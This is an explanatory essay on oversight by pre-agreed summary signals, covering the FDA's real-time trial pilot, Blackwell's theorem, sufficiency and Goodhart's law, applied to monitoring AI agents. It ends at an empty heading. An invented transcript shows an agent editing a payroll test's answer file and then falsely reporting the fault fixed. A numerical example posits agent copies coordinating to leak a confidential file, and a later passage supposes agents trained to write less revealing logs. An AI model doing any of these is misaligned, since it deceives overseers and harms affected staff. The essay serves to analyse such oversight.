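# Oversight by Pre-Agreed Summary Signals: What Overseers Lose, and How AI Oversight Bodies Could Choose Better

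## How oversight by pre-agreed signals works

In oversight by pre-agreed signals, an overseer judges an organisation's conduct from a few figures or yes/no events instead of its full records. The overseer may be a regulator, auditor or outside evaluator, and the organisation, called the overseen party, may be a drug company, a bank or a developer of artificial intelligence. The two sides define each signal in advance. The overseen party then calculates it from raw records, such as patient files, transactions or computer logs, and sends the overseer the result.

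The arrangement lets a regulator with a small staff follow many organisations at once, and confidential material stays inside those organisations. But the overseer learns little beyond what it thought to ask for. How much this matters depends on which signals the two sides choose, who calculates them, and whether the overseer can ever examine the underlying material.

### The FDA's real-time clinical trials

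The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs can be sold in the country, began trying out such an arrangement in 2026. On 28 April it announced two "real-time" clinical trials, in which it receives signals while the trials are still running.

In an ordinary trial, results take a long route to the FDA. Staff copy data from the patient's chart into a separate system, which passes the data to the sponsor (the company running the trial). The sponsor then pools the data and submits them to the FDA, according to Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in Schell's *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot* (June 2026) in the trade publication Clinical Leader. Sponsors typically submit data after each phase of testing. The purpose of phase 1 is to find a safe dose in a small group, of phase 2 to find signs that the drug works, and of phase 3 to get proof on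 a larger scale. With an application for approval, the FDA normally also receives data on each patient.

The real-time trials shorten the route. The FDA met with each sponsor to agree on the reporting criteria, which define what counts as a signal. Software from Paradigm Health then reads the hospitals' electronic records. According to Paradigm Health (2026), the software checks the data against those criteria as it arrives and sends "only the critical signals and data needed for regulatory determinations" to the sponsor and the FDA, so most of each patient's record stays at the hospital.

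The actual criteria are not public, so this example is invented. Suppose the two sides agree to count a fall of at least 30 per cent in the combined width of a patient's tumours as a response. A radiologist measures one patient's tumours at 55 millimetres, down from 80, and enters this in the chart. The software calculates a fall of 31 per cent and sends a signal. Another patient's tumours have gone from 80 millimetres to 57, a fall of 29 per cent, so the software sends nothing.

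AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in people with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Its sites include the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and the University of Pennsylvania. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in people with small cell lung cancer, and in April Amgen was still finalizing which hospitals would take part. By then the FDA had received and validated signals from TRAVERSE and concluded that the technical framework was feasible, meaning that signals can travel from a hospital chart to a reviewer's screen. The FDA has not reported testing whether a reviewer who sees only the signals would reach the same judgment as one who reads the files.

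Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told reporters that the agency was "not interested in seeing that patient-level data right now", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*. Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026) reports that Walsh said this distinguishes the pilot from existing data-sharing schemes. The agency will watch "high-level signals", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

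That phrase could mislead, because a signal can concern a single patient. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told the same reporters that reviewers would see one patient's fever as it happened, or a tumour's shrinkage as the radiologist read the scan. But reviewers would not see the rest of the patient's file, which might show that the patient with the fever had caught influenza from a relative or had stopped taking the drug a week before.

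### The case for signals and the doubts about them

The main argument for the new approach was speed. Makary said that 45 per cent of the time between the start of phase 1 and an application for approval is "dead time", which staff spend on paperwork. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* reports Walsh's estimate that the approach could save 20 to 40 per cent of overall trial time, though nobody has yet measured such a saving. It also reports that officials hope to keep American drug research competitive with China's.

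Walsh also answered privacy worries by pointing to the absence of patient-level data. This argument may be weaker than it seems. Stephanie Morain, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Fierce Biotech that studies have found trial participants overwhelmingly willing to have their individual data shared. With proper safeguards, she said, the privacy side "wouldn't concern me".

Walsh had another reason, which applies well beyond medicine. *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Walsh calling the FDA "overloaded with data" and asking, "Can we make a decision based on less information?" An agency could test this by having one team of reviewers decide from the signals and another from the full submission, then counting how often they disagreed. The two trials allow such a comparison, because Makary said the FDA would at first take the routine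 data as well as the real-time feed and reassess at the end of the pilot. But in April the agency was still asking the public which methods could measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions, so it seems not to have had a method ready.

Critics questioned whether the records behind the signals would be sound. Sarah Moeller, a consultant on regulatory inspections whom Schell quotes, pointed out that a fast feed does not establish that patients gave proper consent, or that anyone monitored and queried the data. Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), lawyers who advise drug companies, make a related point in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*. They note that the slow steps the FDA wants to skip include cleaning the data, and that they have seen many cases in which uncleaned data was misleading because of collection errors or events that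 nobody had recorded at first. A mistake in a patient's chart carries over into the signal and reaches the FDA sooner. Raw records have the same problem, so they also need to be checked by someone who knows how to read them.

Overseers can also react to signals too early. Tobolowsky and Valentine warn that reading data on a rolling basis raises the risk of false conclusions. Suppose a drug does nothing, and reviewers apply a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If they apply it to ten independent batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Successive looks at one growing trial overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it would stay well above 5 per cent unless statisticians used established methods to correct for the repeated looks. Tobolowsky and Valentine could not tell whether FDA reviewers with a live feed would keep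 to the trial's own statistical plan.

They also raise practical problems. In many trials the sponsor must stay blinded, or unaware of the results, until the end, and it is unclear how the FDA could discuss a worrying signal without revealing something about them. Such trials often have an independent safety board that monitors the accumulating data, and its advice might conflict with the FDA's. The lawyers argue most strongly for meetings between the agency and sponsors, since in their experience conversation has often resolved a bad first reading of the data. Walsh said the feed was not meant to replace formal meetings, though Tobolowsky and Valentine understood that it might eventually make some of them unnecessary.

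The participants reply that the approach need not lower standards. Paul Burton, Amgen's chief medical officer, told Schell that "pragmatic does not mean less rigorous", and Paradigm Health describes its data as traceable and auditable. Both have a stake in the outcome. If the data are traceable, though, an FDA reviewer could in principle follow a doubtful signal back to the chart, which would answer much of Moeller's objection. Tracing signals would not help with an event that never produced one.

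### Where the wider pilot stands

The FDA planned to move quickly to a larger pilot. It asked for public comments by 29 May 2026, and intended to publish selection criteria in July and choose participants in August. Its request for comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), is much broader than the April announcement. It covers AI in recruitment, dosing, safety monitoring and other areas, but proposes no signals or thresholds and never uses the phrase "real time". RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that industry and academic respondents wanted the agency to explain its aims and set up a governance structure with specific metrics.

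Makary and Walsh both left the FDA soon after the announcement, and the agency extended the comment period to 29 June. Companies remained interested. *The Sponsor Consensus*, by Paradigm Health in Clinical Leader, counts 20 comments from sponsors, all in favour of the shift to real-time review, with conditions for making it trustworthy. The sponsors saw less value in real-time review for small, closely monitored studies that give a drug to people for the first time, but the FDA's proposed pilot covers early-phase trials.

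The July and August dates appear to have passed without result, and by early December 2026 the FDA seemed to have published neither selection criteria nor a list of participants. Schell's survey of federal trial initiatives, *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, dated 3 November, listed only the two original trials and the request for comments on this topic. In late November the FDA's web page on speeding up early-stage research featured a different pilot, on permission to start first-in-human trials, and did not mention the real-time one.

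The US health department has meanwhile taken up the idea too. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) describes SURPASS, a programme that a federal health research agency launched on 30 September. It will fund teams over five years to try new trial designs, including trials that analyse data as they run. The FDA helped to plan SURPASS, but the programme is about how to run trials, and it is still an open question whether its teams will send the regulator signals in place of records.

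### Four steps, and who controls them

The FDA's trials have four steps: choosing the signal, calculating it, sending it and acting on it. The same steps occur wherever an overseer relies on pre-agreed signals, and something can go wrong at each.

| Step | Who controls it in the FDA's trials | What does not appear to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the signal | The FDA and the sponsor, in meetings | The criteria and their thresholds |
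| Calculating it | Paradigm Health's software, working from charts that hospital staff write | How often the software misses or misreads an event |
| Sending it | Paradigm Health's platform, which reports to the sponsor and the FDA at the same time | Exactly which data travel with each signal |
| Acting on it | The FDA's review committees | Any rule that ties a given signal to a given decision |

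Accounts differ slightly on how the signals are chosen. Paradigm Health writes of "FDA-defined" data points, while the FDA describes meeting with the sponsor to establish the criteria. These accounts can both be true. Involving the sponsor makes sense because it knows the drug best, but it also has the most to gain from criteria that favor it. Without seeing the criteria, an outsider cannot judge whether the sponsor's knowledge or its self-interest had more influence on them.

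In most arrangements of this kind, the overseen party calculates its own figures, as banks and AI developers generally do. AstraZeneca and Amgen have instead handed the calculation to an outside company, Paradigm Health, which removes the most obvious opportunity for a sponsor to slant a result. The calculation is still not independent in every sense. In a release of 30 June, Paradigm Health (2026) called itself the sole technology provider for the two trials and reported talks with more than 20 large drug companies about further ones. When they announced the trials, neither the company nor the FDA said who pays for the software. All trials in the programme will use this one platform, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA launches pilot for real time clinical trials*, so a fault in it could affect every trial in the same way.

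Walsh said that the review committees would decide for themselves how to use what they saw. This freedom suits an experiment, but it also means that sponsors cannot know beforehand how the FDA will respond to a signal, and outsiders have no way to check afterwards whether it responded as it should have.

### Three levels of access

Overseers also differ in what they may see besides the signals. An overseer with signals only receives the agreed figures or events and has no right to see the information behind them. It can ask for an explanation if a figure looks odd, but the overseen party decides how much to explain.

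Triggered access adds a right to see the raw records when a signal crosses an agreed line. For example, a regulator might be entitled to open the patient files once more than 5 per cent of patients have had a serious reaction. This keeps most records private most of the time and concentrates the overseer's effort where trouble seems likely. It fails if the signal misses the problem or the overseen party calculates it wrongly, because the line is then never crossed and the overseer can't open the files.

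Standing access is a right to see raw records at any time, without a trigger. Instead of reading everything, the overseer can draw a random sample and compare it with the signals it has received. The overseen party has no say in which records are sampled. The overseer needs staff to read the sample and a way to keep it confidential.

The FDA's live feed is at the first level, since reviewers get signals and have said that they do not want the files. The agency as a whole has access to more, because it still receives the routine data from these trials, and US regulations separately allow its inspectors to see and copy the records that trial doctors keep. Its reviewers can experiment with less information because they can get more if they want it. An overseer that started with signals alone would not have that extra information to fall back on.

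### Transcripts, agents and chains of thought

For an AI developer, the nearest thing to a patient file is a transcript. Most of the systems at issue run on language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot uses a language model to answer questions, while an agent uses one to pursue a task over many steps. The agent can use tools to search the web, run programs or edit files, then look at the result and choose what to do next. A single task may take hundreds of steps without anyone watching.

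The transcript is the full log of such a run. It contains the instructions the agent received, the messages it wrote, its actions and the results its tools returned. If the developer keeps it, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers. The chain of thought can show why an agent did something, but it may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model made its choice.

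The invented transcript below is far shorter than a real one. A company has asked an agent to fix a payroll program that underpays some staff for overtime.

| Entry in the log | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Find the fault in the overtime calculation and fix it. All 40 automatic tests should pass. |
| Tool result | 37 tests pass. 3 fail, because the program's overtime pay is lower than the amount in the file of expected answers. |
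| Chain of thought | "The fault is somewhere in the rounding code, which is long and tangled. The tests only compare the output with the answer file. If I change the three expected amounts, they will pass." |
| Action | The agent opens the answer file and replaces three amounts with the lower ones. |
| Tool result | 40 tests pass. |
| Final message | The overtime fault is fixed and all tests pass. |

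A developer that had agreed to report on its agent's coding work might reduce this run to one line: "Tasks completed: 1 of 1. Tests passed: 40 of 40."

The test count is correct, but the payroll program still underpays people. AI researchers call this cheating, or reward hacking, because the agent scored well in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Anyone who read the log would notice, even without the chain of thought, because the log includes the edit to the answer file. The agent's closing message is no more useful than the one-line summary.

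An overseer at the first level of access would see a perfect score. Triggered access would not help if the agreed trigger were, say, a pass rate below 90 per cent, because this run's pass rate is 100 per cent. An overseer with standing access could find the edit, but only if it happened to pick this log from what might be many thousands, and the reader knew why an agent repairing a payroll program should not edit the answer file.

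## What a summary leaves out, in numbers

The one-line report on the payroll repair was accurate but left out the edit to the answer file. A summary can lose information even when nobody lies or miscounts. To separate this loss from other problems, we assume for now that developers calculate every figure honestly and correctly, and that nobody behaves differently because an overseer is watching.

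### Twenty flagged runs in a thousand

All the figures in this example are invented. Two AI developers each run an agent 1,000 times, and a monitoring program flags any run that looks suspicious. Both developers send the overseer the same signal, 20 flagged runs in 1,000.

At one developer, the flags were trivial. The agent tried to open a folder without permission, got an error message and carried on. At the other, all 20 flags came from one coordinated plan, in which copies of the agent each sent a small piece of a confidential file to the same outside address.

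An overseer that receives this count from a developer has to judge which case it is facing. Suppose its prior, the estimate it held before the report arrived, was a 10 per cent chance of a coordinated plan. If a count of 20 is equally likely in both cases, the overseer still puts the chance at 10 per cent after reading the report.

Now let the overseer read one of the flagged transcripts. In the bad case, the transcript shows signs of coordination with probability 0.9. In the good case the probability is 0.01, since an innocent run can occasionally look odd. If the signs are there, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of a coordinated plan:

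(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91

So a transcript with such signs raises the estimate from 10 per cent to about 91 per cent, and one without them lowers it to about 1 per cent.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose intervening causes a loss of 1 and prevents the harm, while missing the bad case causes a loss of 20. The overseer should then intervene whenever it thinks the chance of the bad case is above 1 in 20.

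| What the overseer does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Always intervenes | 1 |
| Reads one flagged transcript and intervenes if it shows coordination | 0.099 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 ≈ 0.30 |
| Knows the truth and intervenes only in the bad case | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |

With the count alone, the best policy is to intervene every time, at a loss of 1. Access to one transcript reduces the loss by about 0.70, to about 0.30. A second flagged transcript would reduce it by only another 0.16, to about 0.14, if its contents were independent of the first one's in each case.

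A transcript's value also depends on the prior. At a prior of 1 per cent, one transcript is worth about 0.16, because the overseer would seldom need it. Above roughly 34 per cent it is worth nothing, because the overseer would intervene even if the transcript were clean. Transcripts are most useful to an overseer whose decision could go either way.

Which transcript the overseer opens also matters. A run drawn at random from all 1,000 has only a 2 per cent chance of being flagged. If unflagged runs show no signs of the plan, a single clean random run barely lowers the estimate, and the overseer would still intervene. It would need about 40 clean random runs before it could justify not intervening. So the flags can still help the overseer choose what to read, even though the number of flags doesn't help it tell the two cases apart.

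### Blackwell's theorem

The direction of this result does not depend on the invented figures. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. One answer is when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first alone by discarding details, merging categories or adding random noise. A summary produced from a record in this way never helps any decision-maker more than the record does.

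Anyone who holds the record can work out the summary, then do whatever they would have done with the summary alone. They can also do other things, some of which may turn out better.

Formally, let θ be the truth (here, good case or bad case), x the record and z the summary. Then z is a garbling of x if

P(z | θ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) · Q(z | x)

where Q is the rule that turns records into summaries, and Q does not depend on θ. For every prior and every set of losses, the lowest expected loss an overseer can reach with x is no higher than the lowest it can reach with z. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, gives a very short proof. The decision rules available to someone with the record include all those available to someone with the summary, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. Van Rooyen shows that the same argument covers many decision-makers who must follow rules, such as a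 requirement to treat two groups equally.

A report fails the condition on Q if the developer adds something it knows from elsewhere, such as an engineer's account of how the agent was set up. The report is then no longer a garbling of the transcripts, and an overseer could learn things from it that no transcript contains.

The online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, from QuantEcon, has a small numerical example that can be applied to a reporting form. A reader sorts logs into "fine", "unclear" and "alarming". If all is well, the three labels come up with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and if something is wrong, with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. But the form has boxes only for "fine" and "alarming", so the reader tosses a coin to choose a box for each unclear log. The ticked box is then right three times in four. Starting from even odds, the reader's own "alarming" label puts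 the chance of trouble at about 86 per cent, while a tick in the form's "alarming" box puts it at only 75 per cent. The lecture's program finds a rule that turns the three labels into the two boxes, but no rule can recover the labels from the boxes.

The converse of the theorem also holds. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for cases with two possible truths. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving it for sources with a finite number of outcomes, and gives a new proof that doesn't require the number of outcomes to be finite.

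This converse matters to an overseer choosing between two summaries, such as the number of flagged runs and the severity of the worst run. Nobody can calculate either from the other, so each is better for some decision. An agency would probably want the count when planning how many inspectors to hire, and the severity of the worst run when deciding whether to halt a deployment.

An overseer can also bound the loss without knowing the decision in advance. Van Rooyen uses a measure that statisticians call deficiency, the average gap between the record and the best imitation of it that someone could make from the summary. An overseer who relies on the summary gives up at most the deficiency times the largest possible loss. In the 20-in-1,000 example, the best imitation treats every transcript as if it came from the good case. This is exactly right nine times in ten, and otherwise misstates the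 chance of seeing coordination by 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. The deficiency is therefore 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089, and the bound is 0.089 × 20 = 1.78. The overseer actually gave up 0.70, but the bound holds for any decision about this risk with losses between 0 and 20.

### Counting the loss in bits

Information theory has a counterpart to Blackwell's theorem, the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, I(θ; x), the average amount by which seeing x reduces uncertainty about θ. If the summary z depends on the truth only through the record x, then

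I(θ; z) ≤ I(θ; x)

Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a course on information theory, states, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof expands I(θ; x, z), the information about θ in the record x and summary z together, in two ways. The summary adds nothing once someone has the record, so I(θ; x) = I(θ; z) + I(θ; x | z). The last term, which cannot be negative, is exactly the information about θ that the summary lost.

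In the example, the overseer starts with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which case it faces. The count removes none of that uncertainty, while one flagged transcript removes about 0.35 bits on average, roughly three quarters of it.

Bits are a poor guide to choosing between summaries, though. A garbling has at most as many bits as its source, but a summary with more bits than another isn't necessarily better for every decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that Blackwell's ranking depends on more than the amount of information. A summary could carry a lot of information about how common an agent's ordinary errors are but very little about the one error that would justify shutting it down.

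### When a summary loses nothing

Both results allow for a tie, and some summaries achieve it. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistics as reducing data, which "by its mere bulk is incapable of entering the mind", to a few quantities that ideally keep all the relevant information. Fisher called a statistic sufficient for an unknown quantity if no other statistic from the same sample gives additional information about that quantity.

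Hodges's encyclopedia article *Sufficiency* explains this with four tosses of a coin. Six of the 16 possible sequences have exactly two heads. If the tosses are independent and the chance of heads is the same each time, those six sequences are equally likely, whatever that chance is. So someone estimating the chance of heads needs to know only the number of heads, and gains nothing by learning which of the six sequences occurred.

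The same reasoning applies to 1,000 runs of an agent. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to place 20 flags among 1,000 runs, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. If every run has the same chance of a flag and no run affects another, knowing which runs were flagged adds nothing to an estimate of that chance. An overseer who only wanted to know how often the agent triggers the monitor would then have no statistical reason to open a transcript.

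But a summary is sufficient only for a stated question and only if the model behind it is correct. A coordinated plan makes the model wrong because the flagged runs are no longer independent, and the count hides the evidence of this. Hodges points out that published statistics in general have this problem, since a sufficient summary throws away exactly the information a reader would need to test the model. With only the number of successes in a series of trials, a reader cannot tell whether the trials depended on one another or whether the success rate drifted over time.

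Scientists often report only the average and the variance (a measure of spread) of their measurements, which is enough if the measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. But Hodges warns that if extreme values are slightly more common than that distribution allows, the two figures may lose much or even most of the information about the true centre. Information can also be lost when the data are normal. Fisher compared two standard ways of estimating the spread of such data, and found that a researcher using the average size of the deviations would need 14 per cent more observations to do as well as one using their squares.

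Deciding what counts as relevant also takes judgment. Fisher mentions tables that compare recovery from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. One school of statisticians treated the proportion of vaccinated patients as relevant, and others dismissed it. When an overseer and a developer agree on a signal, they settle such questions in advance, and they lose information about the questions neither of them thought to ask.

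### What counts and averages remove

Rare cases are the easiest to lose in a summary. If an agent's mistakes cost an average of $2 a run over 1,000 runs, they may have cost $2 in every run, or $2,000 in one run and nothing in the rest. Rare records can also be the most useful to read. Blackwell considers a test of whether two traits are linked in a specified way. The tester knows how common each trait is and can sample from any of four groups: people with the first trait, people without the first, people with the second, and people without the second. Sampling the rarest group is always the most informative choice.

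An average can also hide differences between groups. Van Rooyen compares two tests with the same average error rate. The first is equally noisy for two groups of people, while the second is perfect for one group and twice as noisy as the first test for the other. The tests are equally good for an ordinary decision. But if the decision-maker must have equal error rates in both groups, the second test is useless, because every permissible rule ignores its results.

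A total omits the order and timing of events. An agent that asked for permission and then deleted a database adds the same two entries to a tally as one that deleted the database and then asked. Twenty flags spread over a year also give the same count as twenty flags in the last week, though the recent cluster might mean that something had just gone wrong.

Totals also drop the links between cases, which were the only difference between the two developers in the example. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents that hold separate private files. Scores for the team's final product did not reflect most of the failures between agents. An agent could falsely claim that something was available, or two agents' records could contradict each other, without affecting the score. Replacing the lead agent changed the scores significantly, but replacing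 the specialists working with it produced about as many gains as losses. Longer final products also tended to score higher, whatever the other agents had done.

Counts also leave out reasons. A tally of edited files might have included the payroll agent's edit, but it would not have distinguished that edit from an honest correction to a wrong answer file, whereas the agent's chain of thought made the difference clear.

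A summary signal also omits whatever its definition does not cover. *Mingbird* (2026) compared software that lets small AI models use tools. One program used no tools in 21 of its 72 runs. Another lost eight runs to dropped connections but recorded them as completed. A test that scores only the finished work would mark all of these runs as wrong answers, although an engineer would need different repairs for a model that reasons badly and a program that never starts.

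A definition of success can be too loose in the same way. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied four further checks to 84 recorded passes, and only 19 met all four. Between a third and a half of the flagged tasks failed only one check, so an overseer who dropped that check would have accepted them.

Scores vary greatly in how much they conceal. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports audits that checked run logs from 15 agent benchmarks for flaws in the test procedure that could affect the score. The auditors found such flaws in 331 of 494 logs (67 per cent) from one benchmark, but found none in five sets of logs. Some sets contained only logs that already looked suspicious, so these figures do not show how common the flaws are overall. But the sets where the auditors found none suggest that a well-built score can sometimes replace the log, at least for the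 flaws they knew to look for.

### What the theorem assumes

Blackwell's theorem compares sources of information without counting the effort of reading them. QuantEcon notes that once information has a price, a buyer should stop when the next piece costs more than it is worth. In the 20-in-1,000 example, if reading each transcript took effort worth 0.2, an overseer should read one and stop, unless it had reason to expect more value from later ones.

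The theorem also assumes that the overseer makes the best use of what it reads. Suppose a reviewer spots the signs of coordination in only half of the bad transcripts, but believes the figure is 90 per cent. The reviewer would stand down too readily, and the expected loss would be about 1.06, slightly worse than always intervening without opening a transcript.

Overseers also don't usually have a prior as exact as 10 per cent. Under a related theorem by I. J. Good, free evidence is always worth having before a decision. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, the philosophers Bradley and Steele show that this theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. An overseer who could say only that the chance of a coordinated plan was between 1 and 40 per cent would have imprecise beliefs of this kind. By the calculation above,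 a transcript is worth something at the lower end of that range and nothing at the upper end.

The largest assumption is that the record stays the same when somebody starts reading it. In some games, a player who is better informed does worse because the other players know this and adjust. If a developer knew that the overseer would read flagged transcripts, it might train its agents to write less revealing ones. If the chance of seeing coordination in a bad transcript fell from 0.9 to below about 0.53, a single transcript would be worth nothing. An overseer who had not noticed the change would be as badly placed as the overconfident reviewer.

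## What changes when the signals are announced in advance

The calculations so far assumed that an organisation behaves the same way whether or not anyone measures it. But once it knows which figures its overseer will receive, it can focus on improving those figures and neglect whatever they leave out, all without lying. Agreeing on the signals in advance also has advantages that an overseer would be unwise to give up, and economists have worked out some of the conditions under which it does more good than harm.

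### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals might have explained some of this, but that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

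Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. Many people now know it from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart adds that a target can also change the behavior of the authority that sets it. The authority wants to show it has met the target, so it may do nothing when it notices somebody manipulating the figure.

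Some failures of this kind occur without manipulation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which a metric can fail when people rely on it too heavily. One is simple selection. A bank that picks the best of several past relationships tends to pick one that looked good partly by luck, so it should expect somewhat worse results in future, even if nobody reacts to the target. An overseer that picks the signal with the best track record should likewise expect it to perform somewhat worse than it did before.

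Also in the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark was about a figure that stops being informative, and Campbell's harsher law adds that the work itself gets worse. In one of Campbell's examples, private contractors in Texarkana taught struggling pupils and earned more if the pupils' test scores rose. They taught the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores meaningless and deprived the pupils of lessons. In another, police under pressure to solve more crimes helped burglars get lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed.

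Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) gives firmer evidence from 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils whose earlier test scores were on record. Schools tended to punish the lower-scoring pupil more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the official tests, and only in the year groups that took them. A suspended low-scoring pupil may miss the test, which raises the school's average without any pupil learning more. Because Figlio compared two pupils from the same incident, a general rise in bad behaviour before tests could not explain the pattern.

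### How a reward draws effort from unmeasured work

The standard economic account of this problem is the multitask model. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so few employment contracts pay for measured results. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests did not cover.

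Holmstrom and Milgrom show how bad this can get with a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide them between finishing on time and attending to detail.

Suppose, for example, that the builder is willing to work 10 hours a day without a bonus, and that the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on detail. If the owner pays a fixed fee, she can ask for five hours of each, which gives a value of 25. If she adds a bonus for speed, the builder may work 14 hours but will spend them all on speed, so the value is 14 × 0 = 0. The owner therefore does best by offering no bonus for speed, however accurately she can measure it.

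This result is so extreme because the builder can swap hours freely between the two tasks and one of them is indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. For a teacher whose work on basic skills (task 1) is measurable and whose work on higher-order thinking (task 2) is not, the best rate of reward for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how fast one task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of the other. Finally, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is how much the test scores vary by chance.

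The sign of C₁₂ matters most. Suppose the scores contain no chance variation and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1, so the formula reduces to α₁ = 1 − C₁₂. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time and C₁₂ is 0.6, the best reward falls to 0.4. If work on one task makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.3, the best reward rises to 1.3. So a measured target can help the unmeasured work when effort on one makes the other easier. For example, an AI developer that improves its logging to count suspicious runs also makes those runs easier to investigate. But if it moves engineers from investigating incidents to lowering the count, the overseer has probably made things worse by asking for the count.

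The model also assumes that people do some useful work without a reward. Paying the builder a fixed wage is best only because the builder will work 10 hours anyway and divide them as the owner asks. An overseer that avoided signals because of this model would be relying on the organisation's goodwill.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to keep the reward and limit the damage. One is to watch the neglected task more closely, as factories often do by inspecting quality when they pay workers by the piece. The other is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first person can't draw effort away from the second person's work. In an overseen organisation, this would mean separating the staff whose work determines the agreed signals from the staff who look for problems that no signal covers.

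### The case for agreeing beforehand

Agreeing on a measure in advance prevents both companies and overseers from choosing one to suit the results. Suppose a company could report any of eight independent measures, and each had a 10 per cent chance of looking good by luck. At least one would look good about 57 per cent of the time, because the chances accumulate as they do with repeated looks at a drug trial. Companies have taken advantage of such choices, for instance by switching the outcomes they report from drug trials. An overseer could also search for a bad figure to punish an unpopular firm, or a good one to defend its own record.

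A common set of signals also makes organisations comparable. If one hospital reports deaths after surgery and another reports waiting times, neither patients nor regulators can tell which is better run. Announced rules also give organisations fair notice, so they can prepare to comply and can dispute a penalty by showing that they did.

A less obvious advantage is that an overseer who knows less can sometimes commit more firmly to a threat. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that easier access to information about performance can weaken incentives, because the person who made the threat may prefer to renegotiate once they understand what happened.

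In a hypothetical example, a regulator threatens to suspend a developer's product after any serious incident. Suspension would cost the developer 10. Precautions would cost it 2 and cut the chance of an incident from 50 to 10 per cent. If the regulator always carries out the threat, the developer expects to lose 5 without precautions and 3 with them (2 for the precautions and 1 for the remaining risk), so it takes them.

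Suppose instead that the regulator can easily investigate each incident. Three times in four, it finds that the developer is capable and the product useful, and decides that suspension would do more harm than good. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but the developer now expects to lose only 1.25 without precautions and 2.25 with them, so it stops taking them. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, finds a related effect on honesty, which is that reducing the flow of information can strengthen people's incentive to reveal what they privately know.

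This is a good argument against letting officials improvise, but a weaker one against letting them read records. A legislature could require suspension after certain incidents, or the agency could let people who see only the signal decide while inspectors read the files to learn what went wrong. The advantage also disappears if the signal has no fixed consequence, as seems true of the FDA's real-time trials.

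### Ten behaviours and three checks

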